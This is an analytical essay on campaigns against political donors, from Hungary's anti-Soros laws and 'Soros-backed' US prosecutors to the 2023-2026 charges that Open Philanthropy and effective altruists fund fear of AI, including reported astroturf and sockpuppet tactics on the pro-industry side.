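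That autumn the government mailed a questionnaire about the "Soros Plan" to some eight million voters and reported about 2.3 million replies. The replies are weak evidence of public opinion, because the statements were slanted and people chose whether to answer. But the mailing put Soros's name in nearly every household at public expense, which Reid's speeches about the Kochs could not do.

### Three laws and three late rulings

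Hungary's parliament passed three laws aimed wholly or partly at institutions Soros supported. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against all of them, but each ruling came about three years or more after the law passed.

| Law | What it required | EU court's ruling | Situation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education law, April 2017 | Universities from outside Europe needed a campus at home and a treaty between the two governments | October 2020: broke trade rules and academic freedom | Central European University had moved to Vienna |
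| Foreign funding law, June 2017 | Groups that got more than 7.2 million forints a year (about $26,000) from abroad had to register and label themselves as foreign-funded | June 2020: restricted the movement of capital and breached basic rights | Some groups had refused to register; parliament repealed the law in 2021 |
| "Stop Soros" law, June 2018 | Up to a year in prison for organised help with asylum claims that lacked a legal basis | November 2021: breached asylum law | No known convictions |

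Central European University, which Soros founded in 1991, gave degrees accredited in the United States. To comply with the first law, it arranged to teach at Bard College in New York State, but the Hungarian government never signed the agreement with New York that the law also required. In December 2018 the university announced that it would enrol new students for its American degrees in Vienna. It won in court two years later but kept those degrees in Vienna, because by then it had Austrian accreditation, buildings and staff contracts.

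The third law may have had most of its effect before it passed. In May 2018, Soros's Open Society Foundations (OSF) announced that it would move its Budapest office to Berlin, and blamed the coming legislation. Parliament approved the bill in June, and in July it added a 25% tax on funding for activities that "support immigration".

Some governments cut off Soros's money more directly. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *索羅斯基金會為何遭各國圍堵？*, reports that Russia declared OSF an "undesirable" organisation in 2015. Myanmar's junta froze $3.81 million of OSF's money in 2021 and issued arrest warrants for 11 staff. In India, whose licensing law had also affected Bloomberg's grantees, investigators raided eight sites in Bengaluru in March 2025 over claims that OSF's investment arm had disguised grants as business payments. OSF says all its funding is legal.

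### Hungarian opinion

Fidesz raised its share of the vote from 45% in 2014 to 49% in April 2018, after almost a year of nationwide advertising about Soros. It also gained more than half a million votes, as turnout rose. This is roughly what Finkelstein's theory would predict, but the economy was also growing, the opposition had split, and the government's friends owned much of the press. International observers said that xenophobic rhetoric, media bias and opaque campaign funding had limited real debate.

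Opinion on asylum seekers had already hardened. The Budapest research firm Tárki asks whether Hungary should admit all asylum seekers, none, or some after looking at each case. The share saying "none" rose from 39% in 2014 to 53% at the start of 2016, a year and a half before the posters. During that time, hundreds of thousands of migrants crossed the country, and the government advertised against migrants in general. The government therefore linked Soros to a fear that most Hungarians already had.

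Birnbaum told Grassegger that the campaign had not made anyone antisemitic who wasn't already. In its surveys, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, counts people as antisemitic if they agree with at least six of 11 stereotypes, such as that Jews have too much power in business. By that measure, 41% of Hungarian adults were antisemitic in 2014, 42% in 2019 and 37% in 2023. The figures roughly support Birnbaum, since differences of a few points could be due to sampling, but they don't measure how freely people voice such beliefs or how many now apply them to a living person. Birnbaum's consultancy also had an obvious interest in the question.

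Orbán's party lost Budapest in 2019 to an opposition it accused of serving Soros, but he won again in 2022. He lost power on 12 April 2026. *Peter Magyar wins a landslide victory in the Hungarian general election* (Levy, 2026) reports that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 52.44% of the vote to 39.15% for Fidesz. Preliminary turnout was a record 79.5%, and PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) puts Tisza above the two-thirds of seats needed to change the constitution.

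Hungary's 2026 election was only a weak test of the Soros story, because Orbán had largely moved on to other outside threats. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) describes a campaign about war, peace and Brussels. Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, was also hard to present as Soros's man. Ésik (2026) credits him with campaigning hard in rural areas, where he won over former Fidesz supporters tired of corruption and bad government. After 16 years of the same government, voters were probably less willing to blame a foreign enemy for a bad local hospital.

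### The "Soros-backed prosecutor"

Soros began funding American prosecutor elections in 2015, starting in places such as Caddo Parish, Louisiana. He wanted prosecutors who would jail fewer people for minor offences. He seems to have seen that these elections were cheap and drew few voters, so a few hundred thousand dollars could outweigh everything else. Politico reported in 2016 that he had put more than $3 million into seven local races in six states in about a year. The money usually went through state committees with names like "Justice and Public Safety", which disclosed him as the donor.

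Opponents soon had a label for the winners, and they applied it to people he had never paid for.

| Prosecutor | What Soros gave | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Krasner, Philadelphia | Around $1.5 million to a committee that backed him in 2017 | Elected 2017, re-elected 2021 and 2025 |
| George Gascón, Los Angeles | About $2.25 million to a committee that backed him in 2020 | Elected 2020; two recall drives fell short of signatures; lost by about 20 points in 2024 |
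| Alvin Bragg, Manhattan | Nothing directly; $1 million to the political committee of Color of Change, which supported him in 2021 | Elected 2021, re-elected 2025 |
| Chesa Boudin, San Francisco | Nothing directly | Elected 2019, recalled 2022 |

Krasner, a civil-rights lawyer who had often sued the police, is the clearest case of Soros's money making a difference. He won the 2017 Democratic primary with 38% of the vote in a field of seven, and no rival had comparable outside help. The charge that Soros's money helped elect him was therefore fair, and voters heard it often. In the 2021 primary, the police union backed his challenger and urged Republicans to re-register as Democrats to vote against him. Philadelphia was heading for a record 562 homicides that year, yet Krasner won about two-thirds of the primary vote. He did nearly as well in the 2025 primary, by which time killings had fallen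 by more than half.

Boudin, a former public defender, lost his job in a June 2022 recall vote, by 55% to 45%. The recall side raised about $7 million, roughly twice as much as his defenders, and a large share came through a committee funded by wealthy local investors. Brooke Jenkins, a prosecutor who quit to campaign for the recall and then succeeded him, had described herself as a volunteer, but it emerged that she had earned more than $100,000 from nonprofits, one of which had close ties to that committee. Voters still elected her that November.

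The prosecutor with the large Soros donation kept winning and Boudin, who didn't have one, lost, so the money clearly didn't decide the outcomes. But a recall is easier to lose than an election, since voters can reject the incumbent without accepting a particular opponent. San Francisco's mayor had also turned against the city's handling of crime, and attacks on elderly Asian residents had alarmed many voters. Fewer than one in ten of the city's voters are registered Republicans, so the Soros label, which came mostly from national conservatives, may have helped Boudin as much as it hurt him.

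Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how the words "Soros-backed" affect votes for a prosecutor. Experiments on party and funding suggest the label would matter most in a primary or a recall, where no party name outweighs it. In big cities, though, Democrats decide those elections. Published polls tend to show that Republicans who know of Soros mostly dislike him, often strongly, while Democrats are mildly favourable or have no opinion. The label should therefore harden opinion in a general election and do little in a Democratic primary. It is still useful to a Republican governor or legislator who needs his own party's voters.

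In two such cases, Republican officials used state power against the prosecutor. Pennsylvania's Republican House impeached Krasner in November 2022, but the state Senate never held the trial, and the courts ended the case. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis suspended Andrew Warren, the elected prosecutor in Tampa, in August 2022, partly because Warren had signed a pledge not to prosecute abortion cases. DeSantis presented him as a Soros-backed prosecutor. A federal judge found the suspension unconstitutional but said he had no power to reverse it. An appeals court later set that ruling aside, and Warren's term ended before the case was resolved.

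### How far the label stretches

Bragg's case shows why the label is often disputed. Color of Change endorsed him in May 2021 and promised to spend more than $1 million. Soros gave the group's committee $1 million within days, and the group spent about half of what it had promised. After Bragg charged Donald Trump with falsifying business records in 2023, Soros said that he had neither met Bragg nor given to his campaign. Even if both statements are true, a voter could reasonably count Soros among Bragg's backers. Calling Bragg his puppet would require some evidence that Soros influenced the prosecution, and nobody has produced any.

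Facebook's use of the label was harder to defend. In 2018 a campaign called Freedom from Facebook was pushing regulators to break up the company. Definers Public Affairs, a firm Facebook had hired, sent journalists a document suggesting that Soros was behind the campaign. The New York Times reported this in November, and Facebook dropped the firm the next day. Some groups in the coalition had received OSF grants for other work, but the campaign's main donor was David Magerman, a former hedge-fund executive from Pennsylvania. The attack hurt Facebook, partly because it named the wrong donor and partly because so many people by then associated attacks on Soros with antisemitism.

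### The puppet-master story

In the old antisemitic story, a rich Jew with no loyalty to any country secretly controls governments, the press and the movement of peoples. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a Russian forgery of the early 1900s, is its best-known form. Beck's marionettes closely matched this story. Orbán's speech in March 2018 did too, describing an enemy that "speculates with money" and has no homeland of its own, though he did not say "Jew". In 2020 a Hungarian museum director appointed by the government wrote an article calling Europe Soros's "gas chamber", then withdrew it after protests.

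The story has also circulated alongside violence. In October 2018 American politicians and broadcasters suggested that Soros was paying for a caravan of Central American migrants. On 22 October a pipe bomb arrived at his home in New York. The next day Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader in the House, posted that voters could not let "Soros, Steyer, and Bloomberg" buy the election. All three have Jewish ancestry. McCarthy deleted the post, and his office denied any antisemitic meaning. On 27 October a gunman who believed that a Jewish refugee charity was bringing in "invaders" killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. These events do not show that any particular speech caused either crime. In surveys by the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Adam Enders, roughly a fifth of Americans agreed that Soros is behind a hidden plot to destabilise the government and control the media.

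Soros's critics reply that being Jewish can't make him immune from criticism, and they have a strong case. He was the largest individual donor in the 2022 federal elections, giving about $128 million, most of it to his own super PAC. That July he defended his spending on prosecutors in the Wall Street Journal and said he would continue it. Some of the critics are Jewish, as Finkelstein and Birnbaum were, and many object to his grants to groups that oppose Israeli policy. Donors who aren't Jewish also face stories of hidden control. Opponents drew the Koch network as an octopus, an image with an antisemitic history, though the brothers were not Jewish.

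The most useful test of an accusation against Soros is whether it specifies a gift, a recipient and something the recipient did. "A New York financier was Krasner's largest outside backer" specifies them and can be checked. "Soros is replacing Europe's population" does not, and it is plausible only if the listener assumes he has secret power. Some cases are harder, such as an accurate total of grants printed beside a drawing of a man pulling strings. A speaker can spread prejudice this way without meaning to, and his intent has no bearing on whether the total is accurate.

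### Washington's turn

On 27 August 2025 President Trump wrote, without offering evidence, that Soros and his son Alex, who now chairs OSF, should face racketeering charges for supporting violent protests. Two weeks later a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, and the administration began looking for the funders of left-wing violence.

The accusers' evidence came mainly from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies donors. Its 95-page report by Ryan Mauro appeared on 17 September, according to *DOJ preparing probes into Soros' Open Society Foundations* in Blaze Media, the outlet that Beck founded. The report claimed that OSF had given more than $80 million to groups tied to extremist violence. Five days later Aakash Singh, a senior Justice Department official, directed federal prosecutors around the country to prepare investigations of OSF, according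 to *DOJ official directs prosecutors to prepare probes of George Soros' foundation* (Faulders, Mallin and Thomas, 2025). *Soros nonprofit says DOJ investigating terrorism links ‘without evidence’* in the Washington Examiner listed arson, racketeering and material support for terrorism among the possible charges.

Adding up grants does not come close to proving such charges. A material support charge generally requires proof that the giver knew or intended that the money would help a terrorist crime, or knew that it was going to a foreign organisation on the State Department's list. Trump designated Antifa, a loose label for far-left activists, as a domestic terrorist organisation on the day of Singh's order, but American law has no equivalent list for domestic groups. In November 2025 the State Department put four European Antifa groups on its list, but the government would still have to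 trace an OSF grant to one of them and show that OSF knew the money was going there.

On 25 September Trump signed NSPM-7, a national security memorandum directing the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to ensure that no tax-exempt group was financing political violence "directly or indirectly". The table lists the main steps and their status in November 2026.

| Step | First known | Status in November 2026 |
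|---|---|---|
| Justice Department order to plan investigations of OSF | September 2025 | No public charges |
| NSPM-7 and a joint task force led by the FBI | September 2025 | At least four IRS criminal investigations, targets unnamed |
| Treasury plan to review and revoke tax exemptions | August 2026 | No revocation of OSF's exemption announced |
| Faster audits for groups whose leaders face indictment | November 2026 | Not in use after IRS lawyers objected |
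| Presidential order declaring that nonprofits have terrorist ties | November 2026 | Unfinished and unsigned |

The IRS figures come from an internal memo, covering March to July, that The New York Times disclosed in *I.R.S. Opens Criminal Probes as Part of Trump’s Pursuit of Left-Wing Groups* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026), a sympathetic summary, adds that the unit sent at least four groups for audit and worked with nine grand juries. Nobody outside the government knows whether OSF is among the targets. A Justice Department spokesperson would not comment when Beaty asked whether the department was looking into OSF (*We will not be intimidated into silence*, 2026). In November, 聯合新聞網 described the case as still under assessment.

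### The tax exemption

In late August the New York Post reported that aides to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a plan to revoke tax exemptions, with OSF, the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) and the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) under review. Supporters of the plan start from a sound rule, that a charity with a substantial illegal purpose can lose its exemption. Townhall's *Scott Bessent Is Coming for Soros, CAIR, the SPLC* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that charities "must know their grantees", just as banks must know their customers.

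Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, replied in a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials to ask the IRS, even indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer, and that violators face up to five years in prison. According to the Post, officials wanted much of the work finished before the midterm elections. Bessent himself had been chief investment officer of Soros's fund. When he left, Soros put $2 billion into his new firm, according to *An Ideologically Driven Plan to Target Nonprofits?*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute.

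Losing the exemption would hurt OSF less than it would hurt most charities. A private foundation that earns $500 million a year on its investments now pays a 1.39% tax on that income, or about $7 million. At the ordinary corporate rate of 21%, it would owe about $105 million before deductions and penalties. It would have much less to give away, but it would survive because its money came from one family. A charity that depends on public donations could also lose donors, since they could no longer deduct their gifts.

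The planned presidential order would skip the audit. Section 501(p) of the tax code, enacted in 2003, suspends the tax exemption of any group that the president identifies in an executive order as supporting terrorism. Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as ‘Terrorist’ Groups* notes that a group can't challenge the suspension in a tax case, so it would probably have to sue on constitutional grounds. The White House said in April that it was planning no such order, according to Executive Watch's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* (2026).

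### Court rulings

No court has ruled on the federal actions against OSF, because the government has taken no public step that OSF could contest. Rulings in related cases have mostly gone against the administration. AJC's *Fulton ruling hands Trump administration another loss amid election push* (2026) reported that judges had blocked subpoenas at least three times that year when they were aimed at people or institutions Trump blamed, including the chair of the Federal Reserve and the governor of Minnesota. A Trump-nominated judge called one demand, for the names of Georgia election workers, "an arbitrary fishing expedition". CBS News reported that a court also struck down an order cutting off money to public broadcasters, finding that the First Amendment "does not tolerate" that kind of retaliation.

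These rulings would help OSF if it were sued or audited. But Hungary's experience suggests that a donor can lose an institution it funds even if it wins every case, and groups with less money than OSF may not be able to wait for a ruling.

### Grantees and other donors

OSF has kept giving. In May 2026 it promised $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States, with $20 million set aside that year for lawsuits, tracking corruption and defending nonprofits. That month it also committed $30 million to groups fighting antisemitism and anti-Muslim hatred (Pollard 2026, *Targeted by Trump, Soros’ foundation answers with a $30 million bet*). Its earlier major layoffs came from a reorganisation under Alex Soros that began before Trump returned to office.

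OSF's allies mostly defended it. Dozens of nonprofits, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Oxfam America, signed a joint protest in September 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Progressive nonprofits condemn Trump’s targeting of George Soros and his foundations* (2025). Some conservatives defended OSF too. Lawson Bader, who runs DonorsTrust, a major channel for conservative giving, said liberal foundations had a right not to be investigated without evidence of a crime. ALEC's corporate members had left within weeks of a much milder campaign, but they could buy influence elsewhere, while Soros's grantees share his aims and many suspected they would be targeted next.

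Other funders withdrew without being targeted by name. Devex's *OSF will maintain US programming, go to court if needed* reported that the Children's Investment Fund Foundation in London, one of the world's largest philanthropies, stopped funding American nonprofits because it was unsure how the government would treat foreign donors. CAIR had to stop operating in Florida in November 2026 after the state designated it a terrorist organisation.

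Samuel Handwerger, a tax specialist at the University of Maryland, ranks banks closing accounts as the greatest danger to the targeted groups, followed by nervous donors and the cost of an audit, with revocation of tax-exempt status "a distant fourth". If he is right, the administration can do most of the damage without proving anything or persuading voters. The tobacco companies' records requests worked in a similar way, though the companies could not threaten anyone with prison. Nobody yet knows how much money has moved away from controversial causes, because comprehensive figures on foundation grants take several years to appear.

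## The charge that billionaires fund fear of AI, 2023 to 2026

The charge against AI donors began as a complaint that their money would help the biggest AI companies. Three years later, the Trump administration and its allies were saying that the same donors threatened the industry. Both charges draw on real grants by a few rich people and on close ties between the largest donor's foundation and Anthropic. There is much less evidence that the donors control the groups they fund, and hardly any that their money made the public afraid of AI. Reporters have found purchased supporters and apparently fake accounts on the industry's side, while the main election group on the safety side won't name the people behind at least $5.5 million of its funding.

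### From Senate offices to the Department of War

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI advisers through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created a year earlier. Horizon's fellows worked for the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, for two congressional committees and in three federal departments. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for staff this way, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science funds fellows too.

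The critics Politico quoted mostly wanted more regulation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's plan for AI rights, called the extinction worry "speculative science fiction". They thought the money was steering Washington away from rules on products companies were already selling.

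Nirit Weiss-Blatt extended the charge from one foundation to the whole effective altruism movement. She mapped the groups and their funders. In the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she also collected old forum posts by effective altruists and argued that the movement used global poverty to attract recruits, then steered them towards AI risk. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports work on AI risk, wrote that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger, had called reducing such risks "the actual plot".

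The posts are good evidence that some prominent members wanted to play down AI in public, but they don't support Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors. Will MacAskill, one of those founders, wrote openly in 2012 that existential risk dwarfed poverty as a cause, and other members complained on the same forums about misleading newcomers. The poverty work was also real. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired the movement, defends it in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that its donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, enough to save over 340,000 lives.

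In November 2025 David Sacks used her research to defend the industry against regulation. In 2026 The Dossier, a conservative newsletter published by Jordan Schachtel, extended the charge to journalists and the populist right. One article attacked the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to cover AI, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Another attacked Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation with a co-founder from Steve Bannon's War Room programme.

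The administration joined in that September. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported on 15 September that top officials had begun attacking effective altruism that week. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described the Department of War's X post "Americanism, not effective altruism" as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that by 24 September Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

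Much of the criticism was now aimed at effective altruism itself rather than at donors. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, calling the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". A White House memo called effective altruism globalist and cult-like, according to an Axios report cited in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the memo also accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". This is presumably because some of them fund work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.

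Effective altruism is easier to attack than a donor because critics can call someone an effective altruist without tracing a grant. Amodei was close to the movement in its early years and now distances himself from it, but critics still apply the label to him. Critics similarly applied the label "Soros-backed" to prosecutors whom Soros had never funded.

### What the totals count

Open Philanthropy publishes a database of its grants, so critics can check individual sums. The table lists the largest grants that Politico and The Dossier named.

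| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $97 million, in 2019 and 2021 | Running a think tank on technology policy |
| OpenAI | $30 million, in 2017 | AI safety work; Open Philanthropy says it received no shares |
| RAND Corporation | $15.5 million, in 2023 | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity |
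| Center for AI Safety | Over $12 million by 2026 | Research and advocacy on extinction risk |
| Horizon's first fellows | Nearly $3 million, in 2022 | Salaries of policy staff |

These grants total about $158 million, less than a sixth of Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure, which covers more recipients and several other donors. Nearly all of the $158 million went to researchers and policy staff, who can influence officials but have few ways to reach the ordinary Americans whose opinions Sacks was trying to explain.

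Later totals are larger and less informative. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It attributed about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the spending, to gifts to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Even the $611 million includes gifts to Democratic candidates, and Moskovitz had reasons to oppose Trump unrelated to AI.

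### Profit

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and his foundation, Open Philanthropy, also had ties to the company. When Politico's report appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The Dossier infers that the donors want regulation to protect Anthropic from competitors.

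Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that money motivated the foundation, its donors or its grantees, and said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from the investment into his philanthropy. That removes most of his personal gain but not the whole conflict, because a richer foundation could make more grants.

Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced AI models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and favour smaller firms, which would be exempt. Raji thought only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so licences would entrench them. Each could be right about a different rule. If every developer of a large model needed a licence, firms with big legal departments would benefit. If the rules applied only above a very high level of training spending, they would burden the leading companies alone.

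The AI companies did not all want licences. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require them, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". His remark does not fit well with the theory that Open Philanthropy's experts promoted licensing to benefit Anthropic.

### Control

The critics have not produced any agreements like those at George Mason University, which gave Koch-funded donors a say in hiring, but they have shown that some groups depended heavily on one funder. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, although its spokeswoman said it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Staff at such a group may avoid offending the donor without being told to, but dependence alone doesn't prove that the donor controls their work.

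The evidence on Horizon is more mixed. Levine said Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said it did not select people for their views on long-term AI risk. Yet an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that applicants were not expected to share any particular worldview, which suggests that the interest was welcome but not required. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from the foundation.

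The most suggestive document is an email from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND. In April 2023, the month RAND received its $5.5 million grant, he sent a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of a policy network founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff, that it was not a RAND report, and that he wanted it kept off the public internet. RAND said he wanted it kept offline only because it wasn't final, and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its work. The email shows a researcher at a grantee quietly promoting a policy that critics associate with the foundation. It doesn't show that the grant changed his mind. Politico describes him as a well-known effective altruist, so he may already have supported the policy.

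Some critics thought the problem was disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought paying the fellows through Horizon masked where they came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC (the American Israel Public Affairs Committee) doing the same with foreign policy staff. Venkatasubramanian compared the network to one built by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and said, "It's the same playbook". Neither man mentioned the Kochs or Soros. AIPAC and Schmidt are closer comparisons because they are known for influence among officials, and Horizon was placing staff in officials' offices.

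In *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, The Dossier makes the subtler argument that the Tarbell Center doesn't need to edit articles to have control if it can choose which reporters get money. Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, and it places salaried fellows in newsrooms such as NBC News and Bloomberg for up to two years. Tarbell says that its donors have no involvement in the journalism, independent judges score the applications, its staff never see an article before publication, and every funded article discloses the grant. The Dossier concedes that no public memo shows Tarbell giving orders.

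The point about selection is sound, and it applies to anyone who funds journalism. To show that Tarbell's selection slants the coverage, a critic would have to compare the funded articles with unfunded ones by similar reporters, or with the proposals the judges rejected.

### Fake support

Roytburg reports that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. The figures match those in a 2024 Ipsos survey, in which 40% of Canadian and 36% of Dutch respondents said the same. Grants to Washington think tanks seem unlikely to have made the Dutch more pessimistic than the Americans. People in richer countries tended to be warier of AI, and Chinese citizens may also be less willing to criticise a technology their government promotes.

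The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the Humans First campaign in California, and that its website does not mention them. The campaign calls itself a "nonpartisan social movement", but it would be a front group if the Center secretly directed it. The article shows who set up the campaign and who funds the Center, but it does not trace a payment from the Center to Humans First.

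The Dossier also weakens the claim in its own headline. It accepts that Bannon and Glenn Beck, who signed a related declaration on AI, probably held their views already, and says the organisers "harvested" those views. Giving a platform to people who are already worried isn't astroturf, though the organisers should still say who they are.

After Coxon's resignation, some people also claimed that the public reaction had been staged. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, replied that no astroturf campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day, or the industry would have bought itself a better image. The argument has some force because the industry had by then spent heavily on its own publicity, though the number of views doesn't show what readers believed.

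### Outsiders

Moskovitz lives in California and has given mostly to Democrats, more than $70 million by 2022 according to The Dossier. Forlini reports that 70% of effective altruists leaned left in a 2024 survey by the movement's own forum. Critics on the right can therefore call the movement's donors political outsiders without exaggerating. The word "globalist" in the White House memo goes further by implying loyalty to something other than America, as it often does in attacks on Soros.

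Critics on the left see the same people as insiders. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite adopted effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. She and the White House agree that the movement belongs to an arrogant elite but disagree about which elite. Criticism from both sides could make it harder for effective altruists to find defenders in either party, though safety groups that never use the name may avoid much of the harm.

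Open Philanthropy answered Sacks by saying that it supported nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Singer wrote that he had at first taken the Department of War's slogan for satire. Some effective altruists saw an opportunity in the attacks. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" to be misread, and that people were now curious about the movement. He said attendance at its October conference in New York was a sign of recovery after the FTX collapse.

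### The donors Public First Action won't name

The most damaging evidence about the safety side's money comes from Transformer, a publication that generally sympathises with that side. It found that at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors went through the nonprofit Public First Action to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. Anthropic is the only donor Public First Action has disclosed.

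Six people, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave directly to the super PACs, so their donations had to be disclosed. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher, gave the most, $500,000. He said that passing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy.

Cohen is right about the practice, but the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Its spokesman also accused anti-regulation interests of trying to buy the election, which is an odd complaint from a group that conceals some of its own donors. The unnamed donors may be ordinary supporters of AI safety. But while they stay anonymous, opponents can say they are Moskovitz or anyone else, and the group can't disprove it without naming them.

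Transformer's report also bears on The Dossier's accusation, because the Tarbell Center publishes Transformer. An outlet that existed to promote the safety movement would have had good reason not to run such a critical article, though one article doesn't prove that Tarbell's money has no influence.

### Purchased supporters and anonymous accounts

*A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, a WIRED story of May 2026, described the methods of Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. The nonprofit's agents had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. They made one of the offers to Taylor Lorenz, who then wrote the story. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered questions about these methods with a donor attack, saying that "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions spreading misinformation.

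Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by giving their contact details, or a little over a dollar a name. The names may belong to real people who sincerely support the cause, but joining a mailing list shows much less commitment than volunteering for a group like Moms Demand Action. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

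A few weeks before the WIRED story, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, received written questions from a reporter named Michael Chen. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, Chen was software, and his publication had run nearly 100 articles with real quotations gathered by its fake writers. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

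*A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, made the most serious allegation in June 2026. It linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be enemies. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. The first account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and posted generic jokes. In October, around the time the group began to campaign publicly, the account turned to AI and started quarrelling with "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

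Jonathan Doomer's posts were extreme. One showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", two weeks before an attack on the property of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Obsolete notes that people associated with the super PAC had blamed such rhetoric for the attacks on Altman. If they or their contractors were running the account, they were manufacturing evidence for their own charge. That would be worse than anything the critics have documented on the safety side.

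The matching dates are suggestive, but they don't prove who ran the accounts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that almost all the people who shared the posts were connected to the super PAC, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. The project campaigns against big technology companies, and sharing a post doesn't show that someone wrote or paid for it. Payment records or a contractor's testimony would settle the matter.

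OpenAI has denied any part in the super PAC, Leading the Future. It said in a June 2026 post that it does not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations", and that its president, Greg Brockman, gave his $25 million in a personal capacity. Critics doubt this separation for much the same reason that critics of Open Philanthropy doubted Horizon's independence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, helped set up the super PAC, though he says he has no role in its daily work. In June, Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI denied that it was one.

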